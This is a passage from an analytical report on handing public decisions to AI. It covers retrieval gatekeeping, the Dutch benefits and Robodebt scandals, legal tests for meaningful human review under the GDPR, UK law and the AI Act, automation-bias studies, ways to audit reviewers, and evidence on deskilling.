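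Many AI systems contain a similar gatekeeper. To answer a question from a large archive, the software converts the question and each document into a list of numbers, finds the documents closest to the question, and passes only the top few to the language model that writes the answer. Suppose an appeals tool passes on ten precedents, and the one that would have won the claimant's appeal ranks eleventh because the court used unusual wording. If the draft describes the other ten correctly, a referee who looks up every citation will find nothing wrong, because the fault is the missing precedent. Niu proposes that such software record which documents it found but excluded, and why, so that auditors can see whether it regularly drops a certain kind of precedent.

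Niu gives a real case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's software marked some parents as likely fraudsters, using dual nationality among other signs, which led to strict enforcement and debt collection. Case officers could review the files in theory, but in practice could not overcome the presumption of guilt. The software determined who entered the enforcement process, but people had designed that process. Niu also cites the Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, which put much of the blame on rigid enforcement and weak remedies. Routing affected what happened to these families, but it could not have done so much damage without the harsh rules.

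The first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone. The paperwork was far too much for one man, and a body of secretaries, the Grand Secretariat, grew up to deal with it. They read each incoming document and attached a slip with a suggested reply, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

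This is the closest of the Chinese parallels to the benefits office. A referee can approve a draft in seconds, but to reject it she has to go back to the evidence, work out the answer and write the ruling herself, which is the work the agency bought the software to avoid. If a proper check takes two hours and one draft in fifty is wrong, she will spend an average of a hundred hours for every error she finds. If the software improves to one error in two hundred, she will spend four hundred. As errors become rarer, it eventually becomes reasonable for her to spend the time on something else.

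Niu uses the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) to show how tempting it is to accept a finished draft. A lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and the court punished the lawyer. The invented precedents came to light because the opposing lawyers couldn't find them when they looked. Bad drafts are more likely to survive where nobody has both the motive and the means to check them. A claimant who loses an appeal has the motive, but often has no lawyer. Niu would therefore slow down high-stakes approvals by making officials request evidence or record their reasons before signing, and would attach a written counterargument to every draft.

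### Quiet governments

If digital administrations absorb their failures internally, the public should hear about fewer of them. Niu tested this on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 by checking whether a country's score on the United Nations index of online public services predicted whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident there the following year. The database draws on press reports and other public sources. Niu compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems, could not produce the result.

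When a country's online services improved, it became less likely to have a recorded incident the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the index's scale of 0 to 1 went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An estimate from a different method is significant at that level, but it uses only six of the countries, because the others had an incident either every year or never. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than their number suggests. Niu presents the analysis as a plausibility check, and the evidence is too weak to support more than that.

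Capable states may simply have fewer failures. Niu concedes that the data can't exclude this, since an administration that solves its problems and one that hides them leave the same public record. To support the view that capable states hide their failures, Niu points out that the Dutch scandal and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, both went on for a long time with little public attention in highly digitised states. Those cases prove that harm can build up quietly, but not that it usually does.

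Niu also reports that better online services made no clear difference to the number of incidents per head once an incident had become public. If digital states were safer, one might expect them to have fewer visible failures. But this test should cover only years with a recorded incident, and the paper lists all 80 observations for it, so the result is hard to interpret.

Even a much stronger correlation would not show that officials had lost real authority, because the incident database includes private companies' failures and the UN index measures online services rather than who drafts decisions. The case for the Chinese mechanisms depends on whether they operate in particular offices. An investigator could check this by looking at what the software left out and what happens to staff who disagree with it.

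### Whoever writes the menu

Knowing the facts may not be enough to keep real authority either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign the decisions. The informed principal in the 1997 model can choose any of the projects. But suppose software has cut twenty possible hospital sites to three. The minister may study those three for a month and choose freely among them, and the decision would count as hers under the formula (1 − E)e, even though the software had already ruled out the other seventeen.

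She could ask to see the other seventeen. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in a personal capacity, is more concerned about recommendations that a buyer can't get the system to produce at all. The company that sells a model has trained it towards certain values, and the buyer can change the instructions but not the training. The buyer therefore delegates to a system whose limits another firm has set, which the paper calls stacked delegation.

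To measure those limits, Park gave language models twenty business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either halting production or continuing while monitoring the contamination. Each model answered fifty times in neutral conditions and fifty times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy. Park wanted to know how often pressure would switch a model's majority answer from the more cautious or principled option to the other one.

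| Model | Share of eligible cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama, before instruction and alignment training | 67% |
| Llama, after that training | 9% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2% |

In the food factory scenario, neither commercial model ever switched to favouring carrying on in most of its answers, which many people would welcome. A manager could also keep the factory running without a recommendation, and the models were small and the prompts deliberately simple. The differences between the models matter more than how little any one of them changed, because an organisation partly chooses its future advice when it chooses a supplier.

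The training also changed whose interests came first. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a decision, it put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time before training. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. Neither order is neutral, and a company could adopt one without knowing it. It might even welcome this, since Park suggests that organisations may prefer to hand over their most contested decisions. If the system rules out some of the options, people don't have to settle their disagreements over them.

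### Deference and abdication

One could object that following a reliable adviser is not the same as being ruled by one. A ship's captain who follows a harbour pilot's directions through a difficult channel remains in command, and would be foolish to steer by his own guesses. The 1997 model supports this objection, since an uninformed principal who accepts the agent's proposal is doing the best she can with what she knows.

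Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far such trust should go. Some philosophers hold that if an authority is clearly more reliable than you are, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being weighed against them. The argument rests on the authority's track record. Suppose software decides 95 of every 100 appeals correctly, a referee working alone decides 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each appeal can only succeed or fail, the two will disagree on 23 appeals, and the software will be right on 19 of those. A referee who always backed herself would therefore correct 4 of the software's errors and introduce 19 of her own.

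Lange thinks that this is too much deference to give AI. A system with an excellent record may still have missed something its user knows, and the record itself makes people assume that it hasn't. It may also give no reasons that they could examine, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of its diagnosis is left with no grounds for it that she understands. He would have users weigh an AI's output together with their own evidence. His practical rule is to defer by default to a system that has proved its superiority, but to hold back or reconsider if:

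- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system may well not have considered.

On most days, a referee who follows this rule will act exactly like one who signs everything, but she will act differently when she learns that the tool has been citing a repealed law or remembers something from the hearing that is missing from the record.

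The difference between deference and abdication lies in those exceptions. An official defers if she has good grounds for trusting the adviser, would notice if those grounds failed, and would then decide differently. She abdicates if she would sign whatever she was given. The captain defers to the pilot because he can see a breakwater ahead and take back the helm. Two referees might each sign a thousand drafts in a row, one deferring and the other abdicating, so a low override rate isn't enough to distinguish them. A law that only requires a person to review each draft doesn't distinguish them either.

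The mechanisms in *The Chancellor Trap* are dangerous because they can keep the referee from departing from the software's advice when she should. If the software leaves out a precedent, she may never see the evidence that should have made her hesitate. If every other adviser searches the same archive with the same tool, none of them will disagree. And if overriding the software could damage her career, she may see the problem and sign anyway. She can move from deference to abdication without any visible change in her working day.

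The objector is still right that an official who defers on good grounds isn't ruled by her adviser. She controls the arrangement, like the drinker who hands a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, but she no longer decides the individual appeals. If officials everywhere deferred to AI on excellent grounds, its outputs would settle most outcomes, and their society would be AI-driven under the working definition even though no one had been foolish or negligent.

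Lange thought few AI systems had earned this sort of deference by the time he wrote, though some medical imaging tools came close. To earn it, he says, a system needs sustained accuracy in its own field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect when it is failing. Greater capability may make a model more accurate, but it doesn't provide the checks.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes building in such checks by continually adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about the AI comes in. This requires evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. Once referees sign nearly every draft, their signatures no longer provide it, because 99% agreement could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them. To find out which, an agency could have its referees decide one appeal in twenty before seeing the AI's draft, and then compare their rulings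 with the drafts.

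## When does human review count as a human decision?

European law already has to distinguish human decisions from automated ones, because it gives people special rights against decisions that software makes alone. An agency could get around those rights by paying someone to click "approve", so regulators and judges have had to work out what that person must do for the decision to count as human.

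### Two legal tests

The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may take such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

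Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right it gives would be worth very little if one employee glancing at a refusal were enough to avoid it. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, rule this out. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes that an organisation whose employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles remains bound by Article 22.

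The guidelines focus on the reviewer, but the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) focused on the software's effect in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and gave a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

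The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. It also found that the score affected people significantly, since the German court had established that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges were worried that people would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could then demand an explanation from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, but not from SCHUFA, which would know. In effect, the court gave little weight to who formally made the decision and looked at who had real authority over the outcome.

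How far this reasoning extends is unclear. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the judgment did not depend on how carefully bank staff had considered each score. A court might apply it to a ruling that software drafts for a referee in the same agency, or it might hold that a referee who has heard the claimant is doing something different from a bank clerk reading a score.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would make it weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own (The Brussels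 Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The original Article 22 therefore still applied in late October.

### The British rule and the AI Act

Britain kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that copy with four new articles. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. British organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must inform the people affected, let them make their case and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with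 safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, declare that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The legal answer for those cases could then differ from what an observer in the office would conclude.

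The ICO gave its interpretation in draft guidance called *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026). The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, must understand the system's logic and limits, and must consider the data behind the decision. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the design work was done long before the individual case arose.

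In the ICO's example of a human decision, an automatic clock flags an employee's lateness, but the HR manager reviews the record and then decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO also says a human made the decision when software merely applies a simple rule that a person has chosen, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. This supports the sceptic who says that legislators, not the pension formula, decide what pensioners get.

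This guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and the ICO must also produce a formal code that courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In the meantime, organisations have to distinguish human involvement from human intervention. Hogan Lovells explains that involvement happens while the decision is being made and can take the decision outside the rules, whereas intervention is a remedy after an automated decision. An official who rehears a claimant's complaint is providing human intervention, which does not help claimants who never complain.

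Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

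These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products as safety components (InfoCom, *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act*, 2026). It adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

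Under the EU guidelines, the British draft and the AI Act, a reviewer should have the authority to refuse, the competence to judge, and the information on which the decision rests. All three also imply that the reviewer needs enough time, but none sets a minimum. The ICO wants the review to happen while the outcome can still change, and nobody can assess all the relevant data in a few seconds. A referee who has to clear forty drafts in an eight-hour day has an average of twelve minutes for each, and could still formally meet the other three conditions.

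Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, describe a slightly more demanding standard for research teams, in which the person who approves must be able to see objections as well as evidence, ask for further checks, and pass a doubtful recommendation up to someone else. Without these powers, they warn, approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may take the blame for results they could not really control. The requirement to show objections is a good addition because a referee who sees only the draft has to think of the case against it herself.

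### What reviewers do with bad advice

The ICO gathered some early evidence on whether organisations meet the legal conditions by speaking to more than thirty employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions in hiring. Some thought they had human review, but it was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied, according to Reed Smith's summary of the finding in *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so this evidence doesn't show how common the problem is.

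Even a reviewer who meets every condition may fail to notice a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken twenty hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only sound suggestions. The study was small and used written cases. Still, it is hard to call these reviewers incompetent or powerless, since they were free to ignore the suggestions and their training was meant to help them do so.

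Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at all experience levels did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced chose the correct category only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

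Giving human reviewers more information about a model does not ensure that they can use it to spot the model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, some with predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

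Officials may be less easily led than doctors. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with more than 1,300 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to algorithms, but it doesn't show that officials check advice well, because they may also trust human experts too much.

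### When overriding helps

All of these experiments concern failures to reject bad advice, but a reviewer can also reject good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The judges could override an algorithm's recommendations, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did so, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. All the judges had legal training and the authority to override, and they used that authority often enough, but most would have served the public better by using it less.

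In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. They also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge. The judge's own judgment was therefore valuable in this trial, and the software added little to it.

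Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. An official is therefore in the weakest position to improve the software's decisions when it outperforms her, which is also when agencies are keenest to buy it.

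A human reviewer can still improve on an AI system's decisions if she has information that the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a statistical tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with recalculated scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records.

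The workers also changed who the county investigated. The tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated, and the workers reduced it to 9 points, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

The most important difference between Allegheny and the Pakistani experiment is probably where the reviewers got their information. The doctors in Pakistan worked from the same written case as the software, while Allegheny's call workers had evidence of their own. If that is right, training and a right to refuse will be much less help to a referee who has not held the hearing.

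Legislators have paid little attention to evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government software. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies give agencies an excuse to use flawed tools. He proposed that before using the software, an agency should have to produce evidence that its planned oversight works and then submit the plan for public approval. His survey is older than the current rules, but his criticism still applies where they specify a reviewer's powers and qualifications but nobody has measured whether such reviewers catch errors.

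### What Robodebt's staff could not stop

Catching the error may not be enough either. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared what welfare recipients had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the recipient could not explain the difference, the system often treated the annual income as if it had been earned evenly over the year.

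Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Based on that average, she appears to have concealed A$500 in every fortnight of her claim, so the government demands money back.

The software matched records and applied a fixed rule. It was not trained on data, so it was not AI in the usual sense. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before, but they had normally investigated a mismatch, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. The new scheme left recipients to find the payslips themselves. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

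Some staff understood the problem early, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised it with the head of her department in 2017. Staff like her could correct a particular debt if the recipient produced the right documents, but they could not change the rule or stop the letters. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so each ruling helped hardly anyone except the person who had appealed.

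The government abandoned the practice only after a legal challenge in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that lawyers had advised officials before the scheme began that it would need a change in the law.

The legal tests for human review apply to one decision at a time, and Carney would pass all of them. He had the authority to refuse, knew the law, saw the evidence and took his time, so he decided those appeals in every sense. But he and the other tribunal members could correct only individual cases, not the system. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time and chose to continue, so it does not show that software had taken control from people. It is better evidence that a reviewer's power to override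 decisions gives people little protection if those above the reviewer want the errors to stand.

### Why a low override rate settles nothing

The legal conditions are only a rough guide, and a low rate of overrides does not by itself show that officials defer too much to a system. In Poland, a system introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. It attributed this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Those reasons make it likely that the clerks deferred too much.

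Some simple algebra shows why. Let q be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct drafts that she changes by mistake. The override rate is then

qc + (1 − q)f

Many combinations of q, c and f give the same result. In each of these three imaginary offices, referees override 2% of the drafts, and every appeal has one right answer out of two:

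| | Drafts that are wrong | What the referees do | Final rulings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 2% | Catch every error | 0% |
| Office B | 20% | Catch one error in ten | 18% |
| Office C | 10% | Change 2% of drafts at random | 11.6% |

The referees in Office C do harm, because most of the drafts they change were correct. This can't be detected from the override rate or from changes in it. A high rate isn't evidence of good judgement either, as the bail judges showed. A clerk who wants a different result can also sometimes get it by recording the answers differently, which is never counted as an override.

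The SCHUFA ruling has the same weakness. A bank whose staff carefully checked every score, and found nearly all of them sound, would refuse about as many low scorers as a bank whose staff checked nothing. That may not matter for the court's purpose, which was to ensure that somebody owed OQ an explanation, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the bank's staff decided anything.

### Planted errors and blind second opinions

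To estimate c, an agency can plant errors and count how many its reviewers find. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag and reveals the test if the screener raises the alarm. A benefits agency could give its referees some drafts that cite a repealed law or ignore a medical report, and stop those drafts before they reach a claimant. If referees caught 80 out of 100 planted errors, the agency could be fairly confident that they would catch between 72% and 88% of similar ones. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be more than twice as wide.

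The main difficulty is making the planted errors similar to real ones. A false citation is easy to plant and a subtle misreading of testimony is much harder, so the test may overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The test may also change how reviewers behave. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for an object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time when one in a hundred did. If the same holds for reading drafts, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves and errors become rarer, and planting many errors will temporarily make reviewers more alert than usual. An agency might want that effect, but it would then need to keep planting errors, and it should not treat the result as a measure of how its reviewers would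 perform without them.

Having a second referee rule on an appeal without seeing the software's draft helps to estimate how much the draft influences referees. Suppose these blind referees reach a different outcome from the software in 12% of appeals, while referees who see the draft change its outcome in only 2%. If the two groups of appeals are alike, seeing the draft changes the referees' answer in at least 10% of appeals.

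This may be good or bad, because the blind referee isn't always right. Two people who decide the same appeals independently will sometimes disagree too. If they disagree in 11% of cases and the software disagrees with a referee in 12%, the software probably agrees with a referee about as often as another referee would. To find out who is right, the agency needs a third person to judge the disputed appeals without knowing which answer came from the software.

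An agency could make every reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong, so deciding first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. It also takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a random sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

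Article 14 of the AI Act requires a limited form of second opinion. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. But both know what the system proposed, so they may make the same mistake, and their two approvals do not amount to two decisions.

Planted errors and blind decisions would not have stopped Robodebt on their own. Colleen Taylor had already found the kind of error an auditor would plant, and a second officer with the student's payslips would have concluded that the student owed nothing. But if these results had gone only to the managers who had already ignored the warnings, the managers could have ignored the results too. An agency that tests its reviewers should therefore have to send the results to someone outside the agency who has the power to suspend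 the system.

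## Can people take back work they have handed to AI?

To take work back from an AI system, an agency needs the legal right, the technical means, and enough people who can do the work. Reversibility is the practical ability to take a function back in time and at a bearable cost. An agency that has the legal right and technical means to suspend a faulty system still lacks this ability if nobody else can do the system's work.

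Suppose a benefits office's contract lets it cancel its drafting software at a month's notice, and it can export its files in a form other software can read. The office gets 1,000 appeals a week. A referee settles 25 a week with the software and 10 without it, so the office needs 40 referees with the software and 100 without it. If its staff has shrunk to 40, 600 appeals a week will go undecided once the software is gone. If it then takes six months to hire and train another 60 referees, more than 15,000 people will be waiting by the end of that time.

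The referees in this example are as skilled as ever, and the office is stuck only because it has too few of them. If they have also become slower or less accurate, it will need more than 100.

### The price of the off switch

Some writers think a whole society could end up in the office's position. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a version of the drift argument in which competition makes people rely on AI. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't, and once AI sets the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take charge again. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to power grids,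 which "cannot be shut off without immense costs".

The passage offers no measurements to support this forecast. Competition might prevent a single firm from taking work back from AI. But if a law made every insurer return to human claims handlers on the same date, none would lose customers to the others, although premiums would probably rise. A tax office has no competitors. The argument is much stronger for armies, since no authority can make rival states give up a weapon on the same day.

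The comparison with the grid offers some hope, because nobody needs to shut down a whole grid at once. Engineers disconnect one line to repair it, replace power stations one at a time, and keep some stations that can restart without outside power after a blackout. For AI, the relevant difficulty is likewise that of withdrawing it from one function at a time, which could stay manageable even if switching off everything became impractical. It would not stay manageable if most functions ran on the same few models, or if nobody remembered how to do the work.

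### What happens to unused skills

Researchers have looked most closely for deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer use, in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage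 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The extra patients came mainly from waiting lists, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

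Another of the study's results fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. On days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI only partly made up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection on all days.

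Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested more directly what happens when AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than how often they found an adenoma because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

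| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three got worse. A modest loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience since the first.

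Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear over time once the AI has gone. If so, people could take the work back after an awkward period of readjustment. Their paper also describes a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held up over three years, although the doctors might have been improving with experience anyway. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI.

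The evidence is more worrying for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%. But when the researchers took it away, the pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. The researchers say these pupils had used it as a "crutch". The version with hints largely prevented this.

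Those pupils had never acquired the skill, so they had not lost it. The experiment covered one school and, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about 15% of a semester's maths curriculum, so it can't show what years of such study would do. AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reported an experiment with 274 participants, in which learning gains were 17% with help written by ChatGPT and less than 2% with no help. Much seems to depend on whether the learner still does the work. Referees hired by a benefits office after the software arrives may never have written a ruling, so taking over the work would mean learning it for the first time.

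Pilots have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This trouble was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying, which Casner and Schooler also studied in *Thoughts in Flight* (2014). The experiment was small, and nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. It does suggest that judgement may fade before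 manual skill, which is a concern for referees because their work is nearly all judgement.

### When the service stops

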